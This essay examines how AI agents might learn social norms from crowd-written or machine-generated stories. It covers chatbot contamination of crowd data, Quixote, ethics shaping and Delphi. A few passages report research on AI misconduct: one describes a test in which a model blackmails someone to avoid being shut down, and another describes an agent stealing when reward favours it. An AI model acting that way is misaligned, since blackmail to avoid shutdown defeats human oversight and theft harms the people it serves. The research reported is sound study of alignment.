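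Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, that looked for responses with no human involvement. It flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk and fewer than 1% of about 4,800 from twelve other companies. The lead author thought the flagged responses probably came from old-fashioned scripts, since they were worse than anything a chatbot would write. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had declined to take part, objected that outsiders couldn't check the company's detector.

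*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence of how often crowd workers use ChatGPT for their work. The researchers matched the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly ChatGPT users, with 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with 1.0% of the submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it for a study at least once. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The researchers had no data on other chatbots, which most of the workers also used.

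That 1% covers every kind of study, including the many that ask only for ratings or choices. About 845 of the assisted submissions involved creative work. ChatGPT therefore helped with 2.4% of creative tasks if those made up 5% of all tasks, and with 12% if they made up only 1%. A researcher collecting stories should expect a rate above 1%, but probably far below 84%.

Amazon announced that it would permanently close Mechanical Turk, the platform with the worst figures, on September 30, 2026. Li's stories came from there, so nobody can now repeat the original work with the same workforce.

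### Keeping the chatbots out

The easiest countermeasure is to ask crowd workers not to use AI. When Xu and Malkin did this on Prolific, the share of participants they suspected of using it fell from 8% to none, though with 50 people in each group this could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well. The researchers still suspected AI use in at least 27.5% of cases, and 29.4% of the responses were now useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

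Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?* describes an optional service that checks for pasting and tab switching while people answer free-text questions. Prolific gives its precision as 98.7%, meaning that 98.7% of the answers it flags are machine-written. Precision depends on how common such answers are. Suppose Prolific measured it on a sample that was half machine-written, and the check caught every machine-written answer. If 1% of ordinary submissions were machine-written, only about 43% of the flags would be right, and a researcher who rejected every flagged story would reject more honest writers than dishonest ones.

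Human judgement isn't obviously better at spotting machine-written text. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had noticed machine-written answers, and most of those 44 had taken unusual speed as a sign. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took longer than the others, typically ten minutes instead of six, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

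Workers also risk little by using AI. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 for which the instructions had clearly forbidden AI and the researchers had decided whether to pay. Since a few workers produce most of these submissions, limiting how much each person can write, as Wanzare's group did, should help more than inspecting every sentence.

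### What machine-written text does to a collection

Personal answers can go missing when people use AI to respond, as one of the attention checks in Xu and Malkin's survey shows. It asked participants whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI, 16 named a scientist, such as Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the 153 others. The others most often chose someone they knew, such as a close friend or a relative who had died.

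The suspected answers to a question about data from drones had a median length of 31 words, compared with 12 for the others, and typically raised four themes instead of one. They were also more alike in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for the others, on a measure where 1 is identical.

This combination could distort a plot graph badly, because Li's program treats every story as independent evidence. Under the formula in Li's thesis, three stories out of 60 from the same chatbot could make the graph require an order of events that no person had reported, if no other story mentioned both events, and four could add an event. A human mistake repeated in four stories would do the same, but people seldom make the same mistake in the same words.

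Thoroughness could also help, since a chatbot told to describe a complete pharmacy visit may well include paying. An agent trained on a collection with a few such stories might steal less. However, the collection would be a worse record of human experience, because the payment would come from a program's account of what customers do. This matters little for building a pharmacy robot, but it is very important for Riedl and Harrison's argument that people put their culture's values into the stories they tell.

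Velutharambath and colleagues recommend comparing results before and after removing suspicious answers. For stories, this would mean building the plot graph with and without the suspicious ones and checking which events and arrows change. This takes little work and doesn't require proving who wrote each story.

Collecting stories from the web doesn't avoid the problem. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026) reports that one in ten of 10,000 web pages sampled in July 2026 showed signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing. The comic strips in the corpus, which end in 2017, and Li's stories are too old to contain AI writing, which gives both collections a value their authors could not have planned.

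### Ordering stories from a machine

Researchers can also openly use a language model to write the stories, which lets them control the content. For the stories described earlier, Kutasov and colleagues asked a model for fiction about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants its model to have. Many of the stories are about ordinary difficult conversations, and the narration shows the character setting boundaries or staying calm under criticism. Although none of the stories is about blackmail, training on them and on other documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a test where a model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down.

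Examples of good conduct alone reduced misconduct less. The same researchers trained a model on about 10,000 conversations in which an AI resists temptations much like those in the test, and misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the conversations also discussed its ethical reasons, misconduct fell to about 3%. This suggests that stories should include the characters' reasons, but it doesn't show that stories are the best format, because the training data were chat transcripts.

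Machine-written text needs editing too. For another of the group's collections, which consists of advice about ethical dilemmas, the model finishes by rewriting its own answers to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%.

*Alignment Pretraining* tested the use of generated text from the start of a model's training. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words), followed by a shorter second stage. In some versions, about 1% of the text consisted of generated documents about AI systems facing temptations. These included science fiction and film plots, as well as news articles, research papers and textbook chapters. The models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of invented situations. The generated documents covered situations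 similar to some of these, but not to the others.

| Training text | Bad choices, situations like those in the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good documents helped even with situations they didn't cover. The advantage also lasted through the later training that turns such a model into an assistant. After that training, the rates on the first kind of question were 9% with the good documents and 34% without them. Choosing between two written options is easier than behaving well, though, and only some of the documents were stories.

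None of this shows how machine-written stories compare with human-written ones. Kutasov and colleagues compared training with and without generated stories, and *Alignment Pretraining* compared good documents, bad documents and none. Neither trained a matching model on human-written stories about the same conduct. The closest comparison is in the second row of the table, where removing web text about AI, much of it written by people, reduced the bad choices. But that text often describes AI going wrong, so removing it probably helped because of its content, not because people wrote it.

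A direct test wouldn't be hard. A language model could write its own versions of the situations in Moral Stories, matched in length to the originals. Researchers could then train one copy of the same model on each set and test both copies on norms that neither set covers.

Researchers can control machine-written stories more closely than crowd-written ones. For *Story Imprinting*, a model wrote each story's dialogue first and the narration separately, so the researchers could keep every spoken word and change only the body language. Two other models removed any story that stated the character's preference outright. Having hundreds of crowd workers follow the same process would be slow and expensive.

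Even so, the researchers can control only the features of the stories that they think of. In another experiment, the model picked up habits and moral beliefs more readily from characters with ties to famous universities, such as Yale, than from otherwise identical characters at less famous ones. If a story generator keeps making its wisest characters Yale professors, those characters' opinions on unrelated questions may unintentionally have more influence on the trained model.

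More fundamentally, researchers can't learn what people value from generated stories. Riedl and Harrison wanted to use stories to supply values that programmers couldn't write down, whereas Anthropic used stories to teach values it had already written down. Anyone who doesn't yet know what customers think about a sick person going to the front of the line won't find out by generating 12,000 stories about it, because the answer in those stories can only come from the prompt or the model.

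### Choosing a source

| | Crowd workers | A selected comic strip | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $0.60 to $1 a story at Li's rates, plus checking | Low once the publisher agrees | Low enough for *Alignment Pretraining* to generate almost 15 million documents |
| Coverage | Any everyday activity, with obvious steps and rare cases often missing | The manners of American children | Anything that someone thinks to request |
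| Consistency | Poor | Good, because it reflects one editorial view | Good, including consistent mistakes |
| Diversity | Best, if people do their own writing | Poor | Poor from one model, better with several models and varied prompts |

For a pharmacy robot, a mixture of sources seems better than any one alone. A language model can quickly draft hundreds of situations, including a customer who can't pay and a parent with a feverish child. Pharmacists and patients can then add situations it missed and decide what behavior would be acceptable. The comic strip can serve as an independent test of basic manners.

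Asking people to judge stories instead of writing them doesn't stop them from using chatbots. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 55% of the AI-assisted submissions contained AI answers to subjective or personal questions, such as those about attitudes and preferences. Judgements from a few dozen people whom the researchers know and can talk to would be more useful than judgements from a thousand strangers.

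## Does what people usually do show what is right?

The stories record what happens in a pharmacy, but the designer wants to know what a robot ought to do there. Philosophers call claims about what happens descriptive and claims about what ought to happen prescriptive. David Hume complained in 1740 that writers move from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. The story method assumes that people asked how an activity goes will describe the proper way to do it. If they do, what most of them describe is acceptable conduct, and a robot that copies it will behave acceptably.

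Li and colleagues, who collected the stories, asked for typical events, not the proper way to do things. Their examples of what an agent should know are that diners order drinks before food and that cinema-goers buy popcorn before finding their seats. An agent that made mistakes about these would seem odd or cause confusion, but it wouldn't wrong anybody. But Georgia Tech's 2016 press release called the result of the same procedure a "normal or 'correct'" plot graph, as if the two words meant the same thing.

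### Riedl's defence

Riedl defended the assumption in a radio interview, Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong*. He said that even when people tell a very plain story, they describe how they would choose to act, so their characters stand in line, stay polite and don't steal. In WABE's *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*, he similarly said that a culture's stories implicitly contain their writers' values.

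This is psychologically plausible. Someone describing a drive to work is unlikely to mention glancing at a phone at the traffic lights, so a written account probably shows better behaviour than a video of the same drive would. But Riedl also told Science Friday that people describe "what should happen, what the computer should expect to happen". This combines two meanings of "should", prediction ("the bus should be here by now") and judgement ("you should apologise"). Asking people to describe a typical visit invites a prediction.

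When the interviewer suggested that Riedl was putting his own morals into the robot, Riedl answered that the values would be those of "whomever we choose to tell the stories". A robot for another society would need stories from that society. Riedl accepted that no society is uniform, but he expected a learning program with enough stories to pick up whatever is repeated most. On this view, television's antiheroes do little harm because they are a small minority of all the characters a society has produced.

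He therefore opposed selecting the stories. He told Vice that anyone who selects them claims to know better than the whole of society what is right, and that he preferred to include everything and find the "average behavior". Jonathan Moreno, a bioethicist interviewed for the same article, replied that choosing stories is a political question and that filtering is unavoidable.

Moreno seems right, and Riedl's own account supports him. Choosing who tells the stories is a form of selection, and so is using stories instead of financial records, which Riedl justified by saying that stories reflect a culture's values more correctly. Riedl's worry about curators is still reasonable, since an editor who removes every antihero may also remove some legitimate criticism of the rules. But the stories are still curated when the selection is left to whoever answers an advertisement for small paid tasks.

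How often an event appears in stories is also a poor measure of its importance. Far more stories mention standing in line than pulling someone out of a river, because people stand in line more often. Yet Harrison and colleagues weighted each event's reward by the share of stories containing it, and called that share the event's importance.

Riedl, though, had the modest aim of giving a robot values as good as ours, not better. A robot that behaves like an ordinary customer is much better than one that robs the pharmacy.

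### When the usual pattern is a crime

The bank robbery stories are a hard case for the assumption that what people usually do shows what is right. The plot graph in *Scheherazade* (Li and Riedl, 2015) contains 34 events. John opens the bank door, waits in line, pulls out a gun, points it at Sally and drives away. Sally greets him, screams, cries and presses the alarm. Waiting in line and pointing the gun have the same status in the graph, and Sally's fear appears only as another event in the sequence.

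Harrison and Riedl, who rewarded their characters for acting out these stories, describe Quixote as using stories to define a space of "acceptable behavior" in one part of their paper and "believable behaviors" in another. The two are nearly equivalent in a video game, where the designer wants a believable robber. In a pharmacy, however, a customer who swears at the assistant is behaving believably but not acceptably.

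Riedl could fairly object that these workers were asked how they thought a bank robbery would take place, not how to behave well. But then the method also needs the premise that the activity itself is acceptable. The software treats "robbing a bank" and "collecting a prescription" the same way, so the researcher makes at least this one moral judgement by choosing the topic, before any worker starts writing.

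Riedl suggested another answer when the radio interviewer brought up the fraudster Bernie Madoff. Villains in stories are punished, he said, so in theory a program could learn that certain behaviour ends badly. Harrison and Riedl's sample robbery story ends with John's arrest and conviction. However, Quixote treats an arrest as one more event that advances the plot. To learn from endings, a program would have to treat a conviction as bad and attribute it to John's use of the gun rather than to his approaching Sally.

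A story's ending can also mislead a program about what is right. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Worried about amoral robots?*, the reporter notes that heroes sometimes do the right thing by breaking all the rules. Police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Rosa Parks in 1955 for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. A program that judged acts by who gets arrested would have judged her refusal to be wrong.

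### Learning from what people do

Ethics shaping relies on a similar assumption but uses records of behaviour instead of stories. Yueh-Hua Wu and Shou-De Lin of National Taiwan University proposed it in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The designer writes an ordinary reward for the task, such as fetching groceries, and adds records of people doing other things, such as jogging or wandering around a shopping district. These people have different aims, so they mostly choose different actions. If nearly all of them still stop for an injured person, they probably do so for ethical reasons and not to achieve a particular goal.

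This is a clever way to separate norms from errands. It depends on Wu and Lin's stated assumption that most people behave ethically under normal circumstances.

Each record pairs a state with the action somebody took in it, and the program counts it as a vote that the action was right. Let Δ(a) be the number of votes for action a in a given state. The votes are pooled into a human policy:

P_H(a) ∝ C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(votes for all other actions)

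C is the confidence placed in each vote, which Wu and Lin set at 0.95. They also shift the votes in each state to average zero, but this doesn't change the resulting probabilities.

The formula comes from earlier work in which people marked a learner's moves as right or wrong, and it assumes that each state has only one best action. P_H(a) is therefore the estimated probability that a is the best action, which can be very different from the share of people who chose it. Dividing one action's formula by another's shows that each extra vote multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C), or 19. If six of ten people turn left and four turn right, the odds in favour of left are 19², or 361 to 1. Turning right gets a probability of about 0.3%, even though 40% of people chose it.

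The program then compares P_H with P_Q, the agent's current probabilities for its actions in the same state. The gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they match and grows as they differ:

D = Σ P_Q(a) log [P_Q(a) / P_H(a)]

The agent receives its task reward plus an adjustment, where c₁ and c₂ are weights that the designer sets:

| Condition | Adjustment for taking action a |
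|---|---|
| The agent is likelier than people to take a, and P_H(a) is below a low threshold | −c₁D |
| The agent is less likely than people to take a, and P_H(a) is above a high threshold | +c₂D |
| Anything else | 0 |

Suppose a robot has two options and steps on a baby with probability 0.7, while the human policy gives that action a probability of 0.02. Then D is about 2.1, so the penalty is 2.1c₁. If the human policy gave the action a probability of 0.4 and the low threshold were 0.05, there would be no penalty.

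### What the simulated people could show

In Wu and Lin's main experiment, a robot crosses a room of 10 by 10 squares to fetch milk. The room contains 16 babies, five of them crying. When the robot enters a baby's square, it comforts a crying baby but hurts a quiet one. The task reward is 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for every other move, regardless of what happens to the babies. There are 48,620 shortest routes, so the robot can often take a kinder route without extra moves.

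With ethics shaping, the robot hurt fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones, and it learned the route about as quickly as before. It comforted more babies than the people in the data did, because reinforcement learning let it plan ahead, whereas those people only helped babies next to them.

But Wu and Lin generated the data with a random walk that obeyed the rules about babies 95% of the time, rather than collecting it from real people. The experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a rule from data that nearly always follows it, but not that people nearly always behave ethically, because the researchers built that assumption into the data.

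They also used simulated drivers for two road tests. In one, the drivers avoid injured cats, and in the other they pick up elderly people with dementia who are stranded in traffic. The agent learned to steer away from the cats and towards the elderly people in almost the same simulator. This is good evidence that the method picks up whatever rule the data contain, so it would presumably have learned to hit the cats if the drivers had done so. The researchers also made the drivers put avoiding a cat ahead of avoiding a collision. That order was a moral choice rather than a finding about drivers, though it is easier to defend because the cats stand in for injured people.

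Real people don't always help. In 1973, the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson had 40 theology students walk past a man slumped in a doorway on their way to give a talk. Sixteen of them offered some help. Among those told they were late, only one in ten did.

If those 40 students were the data, the formula would put the odds in favour of walking past at 19⁸, or about 17 billion to one. Ethics shaping would then penalise a robot for stopping and reward it for walking on. Wu and Lin give failing to help an injured person as one example of why their method is needed.

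### Writing the norms down

Wu and Lin were partly answering *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017), which criticised the idea that inverse reinforcement learning could guarantee ethical systems. The paper argues that people and machines need explicit norms for basic coordination and for reasoning together about morality, and it recommends combining such norms with learning. As Wu and Lin describe this hybrid, the agent first finds the actions that best satisfy the norms, then maximises its reward using only those actions.

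The hybrid that Arnold and colleagues propose, though not designed for stories, would fix one of Quixote's weaknesses. Quixote turns each norm into points, so a robot can end up stealing the drugs if theft saves enough steps to outweigh the reward for paying. The hybrid rules out theft whenever honest purchase is possible, however many steps theft would save, and nobody has to tune the rewards. An explicit norm is also easier to challenge. An owner who reads "wait your turn" in the robot's rules can ask for an exception for emergencies. A plot graph is readable too, but it doesn't distinguish a norm from a habit.

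The hybrid's drawback is that someone has to write the norms, which using stories was meant to avoid. But a robot that only visits pharmacies would need few norms, so the hybrid looks like the better design for it.

Wu and Lin reply to two of the objections. One is that a system that learns from behaviour may inherit people's biases. They answer that most people obey a universal ethical code, which only restates their assumption. The other is that such a system can't learn norms with a complicated structure in time. They suggest keeping a queue of recent records for each state, so that the penalties disappear when a norm does. This would help with customs that change over the years, but not with a norm like "pay before you leave". In the milk experiment, the state is just the robot's position, so it couldn't represent such a norm even with recent records.

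### Ethical by luck

*Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) raises the broader objection that a system learning right and wrong only from data will be ethical only if that data happens to be ethical. Olson's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users. Microsoft withdrew it within a day because it had begun repeating their abuse. Selecting the data carefully doesn't remove the dependence, because there will always be bad data to learn from later.

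Pharmacy World fits this description, because the agent stole after the researchers deleted the buying events. Quixote had no way to detect that the reduced set of events was worse.

Olson's remedy is to give a system a few moral first principles, such as the worth of a human being, that no data can override. The system would still learn conventions from people. When it encountered a new norm, it would look for a chain of reasons connecting the norm to a principle. It would classify the norm as moral if it found one, and reject any norm that conflicted with a principle. If somebody on Twitter declared that a group of people should be hated, the system would record that this person thinks so without adopting the view.

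The proposed test adapts a questionnaire in which psychologists have asked children whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it, or if it happened somewhere else. Researchers would train a system on ordinary moral labels, question it, train it again with the labels reversed, and repeat the questions. The system should change its answer about whether to wear a suit to a meeting, but not about whether to hit someone with a bat.

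This is a much better test than checking whether an agent follows the plots it was rewarded for following, because a system that only copies its data will fail it. But someone must first sort the questions into moral and conventional ones, and many are hard to classify. For example, cutting in line breaks a local custom, but it also takes time from people who have been waiting. A harder problem is that a system that resists bad corrections will also resist good ones if its principles are wrong.

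Olson also raises the objection that the first principles are themselves just testimony from whoever programmed them. Olson answers that very abstract principles depend less on any particular society, but leaves the objection partly open. An abstract principle against harm also doesn't specify what counts as harm, so the system must learn that from experience. Riedl's complaint about Asimov's laws applies here too. Still, people can read and dispute five written principles far more easily than the combined habits of sixty strangers.

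### The Delphi dispute

Olson's examples of purely data-driven systems include Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Liwei Jiang and colleagues had trained it on 1.7 million moral judgements compiled from earlier collections, including Moral Stories and Scruples. Users typed in a situation and received a short verdict, such as that it was rude or fine. Crowd workers approved about 92% of its answers in the researchers' tests. The public soon found worse answers, including advice to commit genocide if it would make everybody happy.

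The best-known criticism, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022) by Zeerak Talat and colleagues, rejected the idea that a model could produce ethical judgements by generalising from crowd workers' opinions. A machine that replies "it's wrong" is giving a verdict, even though Delphi's makers described the project as descriptive. Talat and colleagues wanted research on machine ethics to focus on actual uses of technology for which people could be held accountable.

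Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi was a research prototype and that nobody should take moral advice from it. They also appealed to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that ethics could start from people's considered judgements and look for principles that explain them. In the 2025 version of their paper, they describe Delphi as predicting the moral judgements of US participants. They acknowledge its biases and limited cultural awareness, and explore combining the learned model with explicit principles.

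Describing Delphi more narrowly, as a predictor of what Americans will say about a situation, answers much of the criticism. That is a sensible task, and Delphi was fairly good at it. The appeal to Rawls is less convincing, because he wanted judgements from competent people who had looked carefully into the facts and had nothing to gain from the answer. Workers who judge one-line situations for a few cents each are far from meeting these conditions. The corresponding narrow claim for a story-trained robot would be that it behaves the way a certain group of writers said customers behave.

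### Whose customs go unrecorded

The people who wrote these stories are a smaller group than "society". The writers of Moral Stories and InScript were nearly all in the United States, and DeScript accepted only native speakers of English. Li's workers could write from anywhere the platform allowed, but they had to produce tidy English sentences to be paid.

These restrictions had good practical reasons, and DeScript had to discard a smaller share of its lists than Regneri's group, which let anyone take part. But filtering participants by their English also filters them, to some extent, by background. Someone who writes poor English may know perfectly well how people behave in a pharmacy, though perhaps a different kind of pharmacy.

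In some Spanish shops and clinics, for example, customers don't form a line. A new arrival asks who is last, remembers that person and sits down anywhere. A robot that had learned to stand in line from American stories would see nobody in front of the counter and go straight there, cutting ahead of the people who were sitting and waiting.

A few Spanish writers among the Americans wouldn't change this. If one story in forty mentioned the custom, it would have only about a 6% chance of reaching the four-sentence minimum in a collection of 60.

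Riedl's suggestion of collecting stories from each society would help here, and at Li's rates, a separate collection from Spanish customers would cost less than $100. It would help less where people in the same country follow different customs, unless the researchers already know which groups to ask. People who don't use crowdsourcing platforms would still be missing. They include many elderly people, who Harrison and colleagues hoped would be able to teach robots through stories.

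The stories also favour the customer's point of view, because most workers know a pharmacy as customers. They can describe waiting, asking and paying, but they are less likely to know what makes a pharmacist's day harder, or what it is like to be turned away for lack of money. A few interviews with pharmacists and with people who struggle to pay would add more than another sixty accounts of an ordinary visit.

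### Mistakes, minority customs and common wrongs

Li's cleaning method relies on frequency, so it can't distinguish a writer's mistake from an unfamiliar custom or detect that a familiar practice is wrong. The pharmacy examples below are invented.

| What the stories contain | Example | What cleaning does |
|---|---|---|
| A mistaken report | The customer pays after arriving home | Usually removes it, because it is rare |
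| A minority custom | Customers ask who is last and sit down | Usually removes it, because it is rare |
| A common wrong | The assistant discusses a customer's illness in front of the line | Keeps it, because it is common |

Only the mistaken report is noise. The report of the minority custom accurately describes a norm, so removing it makes the collection less accurate. The report of the common wrong is also accurate, so better ways of collecting or combining the stories would not remove it.

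Researchers could tell mistakes from local customs by asking people more questions. A writer who put the payment in the wrong place will probably correct it when asked, while one who described the Spanish custom will stand by it, as will other people from the same place. Methods that preserve disagreement can then keep both versions, as long as the robot can tell which kind of pharmacy it is in.

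Common wrongs are harder to find because the writers may all agree. In Montgomery in 1955, Black passengers often had to pay at the front of the bus, get off and board again at the back. Black and white residents could have described these steps correctly and in the same order, and the resulting plot graph would have been accurate. Li's software would have dropped a single story about a passenger who refused to give up a seat, because no other writer had mentioned a refusal.

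Collecting more stories of typical journeys wouldn't have helped. The researchers would have needed to ask the passengers who had to get off and walk to the back door whether the routine was fair, and to decide what to do if most of the other passengers thought it was fair.
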